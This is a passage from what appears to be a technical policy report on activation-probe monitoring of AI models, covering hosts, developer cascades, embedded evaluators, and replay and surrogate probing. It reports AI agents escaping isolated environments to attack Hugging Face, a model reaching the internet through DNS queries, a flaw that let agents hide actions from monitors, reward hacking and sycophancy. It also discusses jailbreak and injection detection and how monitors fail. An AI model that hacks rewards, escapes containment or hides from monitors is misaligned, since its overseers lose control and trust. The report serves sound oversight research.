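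The detection study used some of the largest open models, but researchers have so far tried this training method only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. One of them, Thomas Fel, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which Booth calls a bet. A model trained against a probe might also learn to cheat in ways the probe can't detect, so a host should monitor it with probes that weren't used in training.

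### Recall and false alarms on Kimi K3

News summaries of the October launch give two results for Kimi K3. One is a recall of 93% with a false-positive rate of 5.5%, and the other is a recall of 94% with a false-positive rate of 8.7%. Both come from the company itself. The summaries don't explain the difference, which could come from using one monitor at two thresholds, different monitors, or different sets of sessions.

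The practical difference is almost entirely in the false alarms. In 10,000 sessions of which 1% involve the behaviour, the 94% version catches one more real case and raises about 317 more false alarms. How many alarms are real depends on how common the behaviour is:

| Share of sessions with the behaviour | Real alarms at 93% recall, 5.5% false positives | Real alarms at 94% recall, 8.7% false positives |
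|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 92% |
| 1% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 0.11% |

Either version could trigger action by itself at the hacking rates that Goodfire found on benchmarks, but would need a second reviewer to remove false alarms on traffic where hacking is rare. A buyer also needs to know whether the false-alarm rates are per action or per session, since a rate of 5.5% per action would put a false alarm in most long sessions.

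Another question for the company is how it built the test sessions. Impossible tasks encourage models to cheat, so the hacking sessions might come from hard tasks and the honest sessions from easy ones. A probe could then do well by detecting that the model is stuck. A fairer test runs the same task many times and compares the attempts where the model hacked with those where it did not.

Very high hacking rates make this comparison difficult. If K3 hacks in 96% of attempts at a benchmark, 1,000 attempts leave only 40 honest ones. A monitor with a false-positive rate of about 5% would flag about two of them, and two out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 17%. The tester would have to run many more attempts or find honest sessions elsewhere, which may differ in other ways that the probe can detect.

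The test sessions should also be as long as real ones. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives the model a context window of 1 million tokens, and the linear probe that averaged scores in Kramár and colleagues' tests missed nearly every attack in very long prompts. A result from short coding tasks would be weak evidence of how well a probe monitors an agent that works for days. Baseten's research group, Base Labs, may eventually help. *Our research agenda* from Base Labs includes plans for benchmarks based on the tasks Baseten's customers use language models for. Sessions modelled on those tasks would be a better source of harmless examples than a public benchmark.

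Delay and cost depend mostly on what happens after the probe runs, if probes slow K3 as little as they slowed the much smaller models in Zhang and colleagues' tests. When the behaviour is rare, a reviewer would have to read about 5.5% of sessions at one setting and 8.7% at the other, so the second setting requires 58% more work. Suppose each review takes two seconds and the host holds the reply until it finishes. About one session in 18 or one in 11 would then wait two seconds, making the average delay across all sessions 0.11 or 0.17 seconds. If the host only logs alarms, review doesn't delay any replies.

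There appears to be no independent test of Goodfire's monitors on Baseten. The closest outside evidence is Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini, which concentrated on cyber misuse. They expect many of their findings to transfer to other kinds of harm, but they leave probes trained on the model's outputs to future work. Such probes matter for reward hacking because it occurs in what the model does, not in what the user asks for. Their work therefore supports the claim that a large host can run probes in production, but it doesn't show how well Goodfire's probes work.

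The hospital could run its own test on 1,000 sessions that its staff have judged harmless. The measured false-positive rate would usually fall between 4.1% and 6.9% if the true rate were 5.5%, and between 7.0% and 10.4% if it were 8.7%, so the test could just tell the two apart. Distinguishing a recall of 93% from one of 94% with reasonable confidence would take nearly 10,000 sessions with real reward hacking at each setting, so the hospital should ignore that difference. It would learn more from a few dozen deliberate cases like the dose calculator.

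Like Baseten, Fireworks AI hosts models for customers and can read K3's hidden states. It applied the Jacobian Lens to K3 and to the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The lens, introduced by Anthropic's researchers, is a trained probe that estimates from the hidden state at a chosen layer which words the model is likely to write. Fireworks AI's work is a demonstration rather than a monitor with a threshold and a response, but a competing host with this access could install a monitor too.

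### Letting outsiders run code on a shared model

A different design lets outsiders send their own experiments to a host. NNsight is an open-source Python library for reading and changing a model's internal computation. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded service led from Northeastern University in the United States, runs such experiments on large open-weight models.

A researcher writes a few lines of code on a laptop, for example to run a sentence through the model, save the hidden state after layer 31 and double it before layer 32. In NNsight's original design, the library converts this code into a graph, a list of operations and the connections between them, and sends it to a server that already has the model in memory. The server carries out each operation at the right point in the model's computation and sends back the values the researcher chose to save. Many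 researchers can share one loaded copy, so none of them needs their own 18 GPUs.

The server has to keep these users' data separate. When it processes several inputs in one batch, it gives each researcher's graph only the rows that belong to that researcher's input. The graph format also limits a request to operations on the model's numbers, which the server can check before running them. An arbitrary Python program might open files or search for other users' data. Users still compete for memory, which saved hidden states fill quickly, so a shared service also needs quotas and a queue.

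This design gives researchers what they need to develop a monitor. They can try one layer after another and test whether the model uses the information a probe reads. They can wait when the queue is long and resend requests that fail.

Live monitoring reverses most of these conditions. The monitor has to read other people's inputs, which the isolation prevents. If a host let outside code read the rows of the hospital's patients, an instruction to save hidden states would send data about those patients to the researcher. The code would also have to finish within milliseconds on every request and keep working during peak traffic. A linear probe avoids many of these problems because it is a list of numbers that the host's own software multiplies by the hidden states. An outside firm could therefore develop its probe on a shared research service and give the finished weights to the provider that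 serves the hospital. It would first have to check that both services run the same version of the model.

### Should the host have to monitor?

Baseten and Goodfire's arrangement is voluntary, but there is a good argument for requiring whoever runs the computation to do this monitoring. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what happens after someone downloads it, and the deployer may be the person misusing it. The host has the hidden states, can stop a reply before it leaves the server, and serves many customers with one installation. The probe takes little compute, so the host can't plausibly object to the cost of running it, though it would still have to pay reviewers.

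However, customers can avoid monitoring by switching hosts. Hugging Face offers Baseten as one of several providers that developers can choose through the same software libraries. This is convenient for honest customers, but it also makes it easy for anyone refused by a host that monitors to try one that doesn't. A duty to monitor that covers only some hosts would move some of the misuse to the others, including hosts in other countries.

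Users can also run the weights themselves, in which case there is no host for the duty to apply to. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter take 4 GB and fit on a laptop. K3 needs at least 18 large GPUs, which most individuals cannot obtain but a government or well-funded criminal group could. A duty on hosts would therefore have the most effect on the largest models, and that effect would shrink as hardware improved or smaller models caught up.

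People can change open weights as well as run them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) treat this lack of central control over use and modification as a basic difficulty in managing the models' risks. A customer might train K3 further and ask a host to serve the altered version. The standard probe would still return scores, but nobody would know its error rates on that version until someone had tested it. Whoever imposes a duty to monitor would have to decide whether the host must do this testing for every customer's model.

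Another approach puts the safeguard in the weights before release. AE Studio (2026), a company that worked on the method with Anthropic, describes training a model so that dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, sits in separate modules that the developer can remove. In its tests, the remaining model behaved as if it had never learned the material, even after simulated attackers tried to train it back in. This would protect against people who run the weights themselves, which a host's monitor cannot do. But the evidence comes from the company's own press release, and the method addresses only harms that require special knowledge. It would not stop a model from faking a test result or writing a phishing message, which require little or none.

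The objection that monitoring will drive customers away is much weaker for misbehaviour by the model than for misuse by customers. An attacker wants to avoid a monitor, but the hospital wants to know if its coding agent has faked a repair, and might choose a host because it offers monitoring. Base Labs observes that many organisations hesitate to deploy open-source models because they don't trust them, and plans a "safety stack" for problems such as trigger words and censorship. For customers like these, a rule that every host must offer monitoring and publish its error rates might achieve more than a rule that forces monitoring on everyone.

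To limit misuse, a compulsory rule would need to cover nearly every host able to serve the most capable models. A rule with some gaps could still be worth having, since some people who make harmful requests won't bother to change provider. Hosts could help estimate how many would switch by reporting how often customers close their accounts after a refusal. The rule would also need a way to check that hosts run their probes.

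## Monitoring a closed model served by its developer

If the hospital replaces Kimi K3 with a closed model served by its developer, only the developer can train a probe or read the hidden states of live traffic. The outside firm can't build an activation monitor, so the hospital depends on the monitors the developer has chosen to run.

### What the developers run

The system OpenAI described on 29 October 2026 has four layers, and the later ones use more computation on fewer cases. The first layer consists of activation probes, which OpenAI tunes for high recall. It accepts many false alarms because a reviewing model checks whatever the probes flag. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic the probes don't flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), it does this because it is still testing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, meaning behaviour,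 such as deception or unauthorised action, that departs from what the company expects.

The sample catches few individual cases. In the earlier cascade example, the probe does not flag about 950,000 sessions a day, ten of them harmful. A 5% sample adds about 47,500 sessions a day to the 50,000 the reviewer already reads, and includes one missed case every two days on average.

The sample is more useful for measuring the probes. Each case the probes miss has a one-in-twenty chance of being sampled, so multiplying the number of missed cases the reviewer finds by 20 estimates the total missed. The sample can also expose a kind of misbehaviour that the probes never flag, if the reviewer recognises it. The chance that at least one of n missed sessions is sampled is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50% at 14 sessions and 95% at 59. For a single session it is only 5%, so the sample would probably miss a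 behaviour that does its damage the first time it occurs.

The reviewing model receives the same context the agent had. If it flags something suspicious, an investigating agent reviews the whole history and can run code in an isolated environment to reconstruct what happened. For sensitive workloads, a further automated stage compares the transcript with network logs and other records before alerting a person.

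Two kinds of traffic skip the probes and go directly to the reviewing model: OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which its strongest models learn by trial and error, and the company's internal use of its coding tool, Codex. The reviewing model checks all of this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up space, so this traffic is checked more closely than the rest. NDTV Profit gives the sensitivity of the probes as the reason for skipping them. That may mean the probes would flag so much of this traffic that screening it would save little.

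OpenAI offers two results as evidence that the system works. It replayed the recorded behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment. In the real incident, the agents broke into Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that first escape. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay. In September, a model in training reached the internet through DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Neither result is good evidence about the probes in particular. If frontier training runs already skipped the probes in September, the reviewing model detected that incident without them.

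A monitor's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. The July attack began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI had not turned on its misalignment monitors. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model uses tools. It also monitors most workloads of models it ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking and, with adjustments, part of the external use of its models. Customers can't tell from this whether their own requests pass through the probes.

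Google and Anthropic have published more about how well their probes perform than about where they run them. Kramár and colleagues say the Gemini probes run in "user-facing instances", a phrase that doesn't identify the models or products. Cunningham and colleagues' trial on Claude covered traffic to one model, Sonnet 4.5. A research digest, *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026), reports that both companies have deployed cascades that start with a probe. A list from Anthropic of the Claude models and interfaces its probes cover would be much more useful to a customer.

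### What the hospital gets

Anthropic's cascade refuses exchanges about weapons of mass destruction. At the rate in its trial, a hospital with 10,000 ordinary conversations a day would see about five refusals. The hospital's rate would probably be higher, because its poison specialists ask about nerve agents and their antidotes. The hospital can't tell from a refusal alone how high the score was or which words raised it. It can record every refusal and have a clinician read them, and it can resend the same set of harmless questions about poisons whenever the developer changes the model.

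OpenAI also offers customers a flag through the alerts described earlier, but these alerts contain no score. The highest-priority alerts from its internal system go to OpenAI's own security and training teams.

The hospital gets no monitoring for harms that the developer doesn't look for. OpenAI's reviewing model looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. An assistant that honestly but wrongly tells a patient to take a second tablet has done none of these things. The hospital's former probe was meant for such conversations, but a developer with millions of customers has little reason to build one for a single hospital.

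Buying the model through a cloud company makes it harder to know how requests are monitored. Amazon's engine serves GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock, so OpenAI's probes can screen those requests only if Amazon's software runs the probes. It is unclear from the September announcements of automated misuse safeguards on Bedrock whether those safeguards read hidden states, whether OpenAI learns of an alarm, and whether the customer does. Google both trains and hosts the Gemini models it sells through Google Cloud, so it can run probes there without another company's agreement. Where Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry sells another developer's model, the customer has to ask the same questions as on Bedrock. The hospital should get written answers before it signs, including whether the cloud service has the same monitoring as the developer's own interface.

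Some customers have zero-data-retention terms, which forbid the developer from storing prompts and answers after serving them. Probes and immediate review can still work under these terms, as at Baseten. OpenAI's investigating agent would be harder to use, because it looks at transcripts from earlier in an agent's work. The contract should state which of the developer's monitors run on this traffic, because zero-data-retention terms don't guarantee any monitoring.

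### Letting outsiders into the company

An outside organization that can't get hidden states from a closed developer can sometimes send staff to work on the developer's premises. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, each placed one researcher at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to look for weaknesses in its monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

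They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes. The review covered the system as of 21 July, before the expansion OpenAI described in October. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions.

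In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out each group's terms, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's description of all four. Anthropic has chosen the consulting company Accenture for a similar purpose (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

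| Outsider | Length or scope | Agreed access | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Investigation |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Investigation |
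| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected alignment tests | Investigation |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs | Internal signals during training | Monitoring of training, not of customers' traffic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Investment planned over five years | Comparable to an employee's, with details still open | Testing models and safeguards, checking commitments |

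Goodfire's task comes closest to activation monitoring by an outsider. Its researchers will use Goodfire's platform to analyse what happens inside OpenAI's models during training. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which summarises Goodfire's announcement, reports that they will look for known risks and for anomalies that conventional monitoring may miss. This analysis could run continuously throughout a training run. It doesn't cover customers' conversations, so a patient who writes to the hospital's assistant benefits only if OpenAI corrects a fault before release.

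The announcement promises Goodfire "deep access", and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes Goodfire's terms as the vaguest of the four firms'. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of them. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

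Goodfire's commercial position supports that reading. OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to the headline of The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. That is over four times what investors valued Goodfire at in February 2026. IT之家 reports that Goodfire's managers preferred to stay independent and sell their technology to several AI developers, and that Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

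In a letter published on 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers asked for stricter separation between evaluators and frontier companies. At a minimum, they want evaluators to have no other significant business with those companies and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. A supplier that hopes to sell to those companies would struggle to meet the first condition. This conflict of interest matters less when Goodfire builds a monitor than when it vouches for one, because OpenAI can test a probe on labelled cases whatever its maker's motives, while the public has no similar way to check a favourable report.

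Accenture's position raises the same concern because Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It is also talking to METR, which would take part at its own expense. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

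Anthropic's stated plan is broader than OpenAI's. Its embedded evaluators are meant to watch models develop during training, speak directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. An evaluator who stays for years could check every week that the probes on Claude's live traffic are still running. But the announced work consists of testing models and safeguards. Anthropic also says nobody has yet settled what information such evaluators should have or how they should report it.

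OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research's staff may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

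Access to staff is important for judging a monitor because hidden states can't show where the monitor wasn't running. The July attack could start unnoticed because of a decision about which evaluations to cover. An assessor with perfect access to one model's activations might never have found this gap, which an engineer could have explained in a minute.

Time is another limit. Mother Jones reports that two METR researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Six people can read more in four months, but still only a small part of what a large company's agents produce.

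### Submitting a probe and receiving only scores

A score-only interface would let an outsider's probe run on live traffic while the hidden states stay with the developer. No developer of a closed model appears to offer one. Casper and colleagues' proposal for audits, in which the outsider writes a test and the developer runs it, suggests how it could work for the hospital:

1. The outside firm defines the harm and sends the developer several thousand labelled conversations in which a wrong answer could or could not cause serious injury.
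2. The developer runs them through its model, collects the hidden states and trains a probe.
3. The firm sends further conversations without their labels. The developer returns the probe's scores, and the firm works out the recall and false-positive rate and picks a threshold.
4. The developer attaches the probe to the hospital's account and returns a score with each reply.

Withholding the test labels in the third step stops the developer from reporting a better result than the probe achieved. It also lets the firm compare several layers by asking for one set of scores from each. The developer has to do some work for every new probe, but computing power should not be the main obstacle because training a probe takes so little of it.

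The firm sends examples instead of finished weights because an outsider who chose the weights could use them to read the model's hidden state. Setting one entry of the weight vector w to 1 and the rest to 0 makes the score, w · h, equal to a single entry of the hidden state h. Running 8,192 such probes on the same text, one for each entry, would recover the whole vector. The outsider learns far less if the developer trains the probes, limits the hospital to 20 of them and rounds the scores.

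Contract terms may be a bigger problem than the technology. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its agreements with outside testers. The testers may use what they make for research and education but not commercially, and they need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. Whatever they create by using an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. Under those terms, the firm could not sell its probe to the hospital, or publish the probe's error rates without OpenAI's approval. OpenAI wrote the terms for tests before a model's release, so a monitoring service would need a different agreement.

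The access OpenAI listed in the same document also does not include hidden states. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the model's written reasoning. A probe interface would be a new kind of access for OpenAI, though it would reveal less about the model than some of these do.

### Should developers have to give access?

Every arrangement so far depends on the developer's consent. Transluce may ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates security risks or would expose intellectual property. According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argue that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. Transluce and Apollo Research can tell the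 public when a restriction has affected their conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do with redactions in the summer.

With a legal duty, the company under examination would no longer decide what evidence is necessary. The summer review suggests this would be worthwhile, since two visitors found serious faults in three weeks. But they worked from code, documentation and conversations with staff, so their success supports access to the monitoring system more directly than access to the model's activations.

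Tlaie and Farrell argued in March 2025 that evaluators need access to a model's internals to uncover risks that tests of its inputs and outputs can miss, and that the security problems of providing this access remotely have technical solutions. Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about audits. Neither group argues for letting an outsider monitor live traffic, which needs different safeguards.

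Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, or to appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. This probably covers access to hidden states, but the power is meant for investigating compliance and risks on a very large scale, and it doesn't include a right to monitor a model permanently.

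The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its measure on monitoring models after release commits signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This access doesn't include the model's hidden states, and it doesn't let evaluators see how customers use the model.

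In the United States, OpenAI presents its November programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. This leaves OpenAI to negotiate the details of access with each assessor, which is why Transluce got six weeks of access and Apollo Research got four months.

Developers' first concern is trade secrets. CNA reports that AI companies worry evaluators working inside the company could take proprietary information to rivals. OpenAI's handling of METR and Redwood shows that a company can reduce this risk by escorting evaluators and having them use company devices. OpenAI can also screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest before they start. The risk of leaks is a better reason to restrict what information evaluators take out than to refuse them entry, and it doesn't justify hiding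 how often a monitor fails.

Security is a more serious objection to exporting activations. Large numbers of them could help an outsider reconstruct a model's parameters, and every additional connection gives attackers another way to break in. An assessor who works on the developer's machines doesn't need the activations to be exported.

User privacy is the hardest objection to answer when the monitor covers live traffic. Hidden states can carry the content of a patient's message, and the patient has agreed to deal with the hospital, not with assessors in another country. The objection is weak when assessors write their own test conversations.

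A workable duty would set different rules for investigating a model and for monitoring its live traffic. Assessors should be able to read the model's hidden states on their own test conversations, at the developer's premises, and to see a record of which traffic each monitor covered. For live traffic, the hidden states should stay with the developer, and deployers should have a right to scores from probes they specify. The developer should also have to disclose each monitor's recall and false-positive rate, measured on examples that an outsider has kept secret. It should tell regulators and, under contract, the customers on each route which routes have no monitoring, but it should not publish the list, because that would help people who want to misuse the model.

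## Monitoring from the transcript alone

If the host refuses to install a probe, or the developer of a closed model offers no scores, the outside firm has only the transcripts the hospital sends it. The firm can replay them through its own copy of the model if the weights are public, or probe a surrogate model if the weights are secret.

### Replaying a conversation

In **replay**, the firm feeds the recorded tokens, including those of the reply, to its own copy of the model in their original order and ignores what the copy would have written. Given the same tokens, the copy computes the same hidden states as the host's model did, apart from rounding differences. The copy can process the reply's tokens in parallel because they are all known in advance.

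Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*, checked this on Qwen3-14B. They trained some monitors on live conversations and others on replayed ones, and the two groups performed almost identically. Their conditions were ideal, since they controlled both runs and could fix the software versions, the numerical precision and a batch size of one. An outside firm has to find out what the host used:

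| What must match | Common mismatch | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The host serves a newer release or a 4-bit version | The copy finds the recorded reply less likely throughout |
| Adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a model) | The host loads the customer's adapter and the firm doesn't | The reply looks unlikely mainly on the adapter's subject |
| Chat template | The markers around each message differ | Token counts differ, and the start of each reply looks unlikely |
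| System prompt | The host adds instructions that the transcript omits | The reply follows rules that the copy has never seen |
| Reasoning tokens | The transcript leaves out the reasoning or only summarises it | The answer reaches conclusions that the copy didn't expect |
| Precision | The host computes with fewer bits | Scores shift slightly, and cases near the threshold change sides |

Some chat templates delete the reasoning from earlier turns before the model reads the next message, in which case the replay must delete it too. The firm should also ask for token IDs instead of text, because a model may write "unsafe" as two tokens while software that converts the text back into tokens produces one.

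A simple check catches most of these faults. The firm calculates the surprise of each token in the reply, −ln p, where p is the probability its copy gave that token. If the host picks tokens according to the model's own probabilities, the average surprise should be close to its expected value under the copy's predictions, which is their average entropy. Suppose the copy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for an entropy of 0.33. If a missing instruction made the two equally likely on the host's server, the average surprise would be 1.20. Many hosts favour likely tokens, which lowers the surprise, so the firm should first measure the normal gap on conversations whose full set-up it knows. If the host returns token probabilities, the firm can compare them directly with its own.

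### What replay costs

A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token. For a session of 50,000 tokens and a model with 70 billion parameters,

2 × 70 × 10⁹ × 50,000 = 7 × 10¹⁵ operations

A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second needs about 18 seconds for this. That estimate leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which grow with the square of the transcript's length. For a model shaped like Llama-3.3-70B, they add about 3.3 × 10¹⁵ operations at 50,000 tokens, which brings the total to about 26 seconds. At 5,000 tokens, they add less than 5% to the time.

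If the hospital's 10,000 daily conversations average 1,000 tokens, replaying all of them takes about one hour of GPU time a day. A host with a million sessions a day of 50,000 tokens each would need about 200 GPUs running constantly, even without counting attention. At that scale, a probe is no longer a low-compute first stage of a cascade. The firm could instead use a small text classifier to choose which sessions to replay, but it would then miss any session whose text looks harmless.

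Replaying an agent's work while it is still in progress can take much more compute. Suppose the 50,000 tokens arrive in 50 steps of 1,000, and the firm starts from the beginning after every step. Its copy then processes 1,275,000 tokens, over 25 times as many as in a single replay. The firm can avoid this by keeping the key-value cache between steps, but the cache then occupies GPU memory for as long as the agent works.

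### Reading the transcript with a different model

A firm can't replay a closed model, but it can run the model's transcript through a smaller open model, called a **surrogate**, and train a probe on the surrogate's hidden states. The probe has no access to anything the closed model computed but didn't write down. If an honest model and a deceptive one produced identical transcripts, the probe would give both the same score.

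A surrogate is a kind of text monitor and should be compared with other text monitors of the same size. Running an 8-billion-parameter surrogate takes about as much computation as asking the same model whether the transcript is harmful, so the reason to probe it would be better accuracy.

Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, has tested whether probing does better. Its system feeds a prompt or a conversation to Llama-3.1-8B and trains a linear probe on the hidden states to separate malicious inputs from harmless ones (Zenity Labs, *Looking Inside*). *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives the full results. Zenity trained and tested the probe on 105,000 examples from 18 public datasets, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules), injected instructions and ordinary business text. The probe reads the last layer at the last token of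 the user's message.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.996 with the usual method, which splits every dataset between training and testing. Fomin then left out one whole dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on the one left out, and the AUROC fell to 0.912. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a probe can score well by recognising which dataset an example came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the same hidden states 89% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

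The average also combines very different results across datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 99% of the attacks in one unfamiliar dataset of injected instructions but only 43% of the requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts. It also flagged 17% of the ordinary emails in a collection from the company Enron. The choice of surrogate matters too. With Qwen-3.5-2B in place of Llama, a probe tested in the same way caught none of those injected instructions. A bigger model, Gemma-3-27B, helped very little, reaching an AUROC of 0.920.

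Fomin compared the probe, always on unfamiliar datasets, with two of Meta's text classifiers and with Llama-3.1-8B itself acting as a judge:

| Share flagged | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama as judge | Probe, threshold 0.5 | Probe, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 69.7% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 71.2% | 59.5% |
| Instructions hidden in emails, code or tables | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 66.7% | 53.1% |
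| Instructions hidden in tool results | Not tested | Not tested | 21.5% | 99.2% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 79.2% | 68.7% |
| Harmless text | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 3.7% |

Zenity Labs concludes that prompting the surrogate model as a judge is worse than probing it in every category, but the judge caught more of the harmful requests than the probe did. The comparison depends on the prompt's wording. With four different prompts, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions, and its false-positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. At a false-positive rate of 3.5%, the probe caught 68% and the best usable prompt 46%. So probing a surrogate can work better than prompting it, at least for hidden instructions. Zenity Labs considers the probe's false-positive rate too high to use it alone and recommends it as one stage of a cascade.

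The probe estimates whether an input is malicious, not whether the model that received it obeyed. A surrogate suits this task because the answer doesn't depend on which model reads the input.

### Starseer's canary model

In a March 2026 talk, Carl Hurd, co-founder of the security company Starseer, proposed a more ambitious use of a surrogate. *Glass-Box Security* (2026), a set of notes on the talk, describes running a small open "canary model" such as Llama 3.1 beside a closed model like Claude or GPT. The canary could check each input before the closed model acts, or run in parallel and raise alarms afterwards. The operator would write rules about the canary's hidden states, such as blocking an action when the concept "file deletion" is strong in them.

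To build such a rule, the operator runs thousands of labelled prompts through the canary and derives a direction v for the concept. Two measures then compare a new hidden state h with it:

similarity = (w · h) / (|w| |h|), with w = v

strength = (v · h) / |v|

where |h| is the length of the vector. Similarity measures how closely h points in the direction of the concept, and strength measures how far it extends that way. Hurd's example rule requires a similarity above 0.85 and a strength above 0.60. But the notes describe strength as the concept's size compared with the whole hidden state, which means dividing it by |h|. That gives the similarity again, so any hidden state that passed the 0.85 threshold would also pass the 0.60 one. The second measure adds information only if the operator leaves it undivided.

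The larger problem is whether the canary's hidden states reveal anything about the closed model. Hurd wants to know whether an agent intended to delete a file or whether something it read redirected it. According to the notes, he gave no evidence that a small model's hidden states predict what a larger one will do. Without such evidence, the canary can show that a text concerns file deletion, but not that the closed model intends to delete a file. According to the talk's abstract, listed in Thinkst's *Glass-Box Security* (2026), true observability requires a return to self-hosted models. That would make the canary a fallback for customers who can't host their own.

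The evidence is better for surrogates used to detect mistakes. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's internals to pick out the useful steps in its written reasoning, which makes false answers easier to detect. The method kept most of its benefit when the internals came from Qwen3-32B instead of the model that had written the reasoning. But Qwen3-32B was larger than the two models it replaced, which had 8 billion parameters each. A surrogate for a leading closed model would usually be weaker than that model and might not follow its reasoning.

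Some methods use surrogates without probes. In *Proxy Confidence* (2026), a small open model reads what a closed agent saw and did, then answers whether the action was correct, and the probability it assigns to that answer is the score. *Sightline* (2026) uses a surrogate's attention to estimate which parts of a prompt influenced a closed model's output. It separately tests how well these estimates predict the closed model's behaviour, as anyone using a surrogate should.

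### Testing whether the original hidden states matter

Surrogates and imperfect replays would be good enough if a monitor gained little from the hidden states that produced an answer. Oldfield and colleagues measured that gain on questions whose answers the transcript doesn't directly show.

Their main task concerns sycophancy. The model reads a real anecdote from an online forum and says whether its author was in the wrong, answering only A or B. The user adds a hint, such as a remark that the author seems to be in the wrong. The researchers also ask for an answer without the hint. They keep only the cases where the model agreed with the hint when it was given, and the monitor has to predict whether the model would have answered differently without it.

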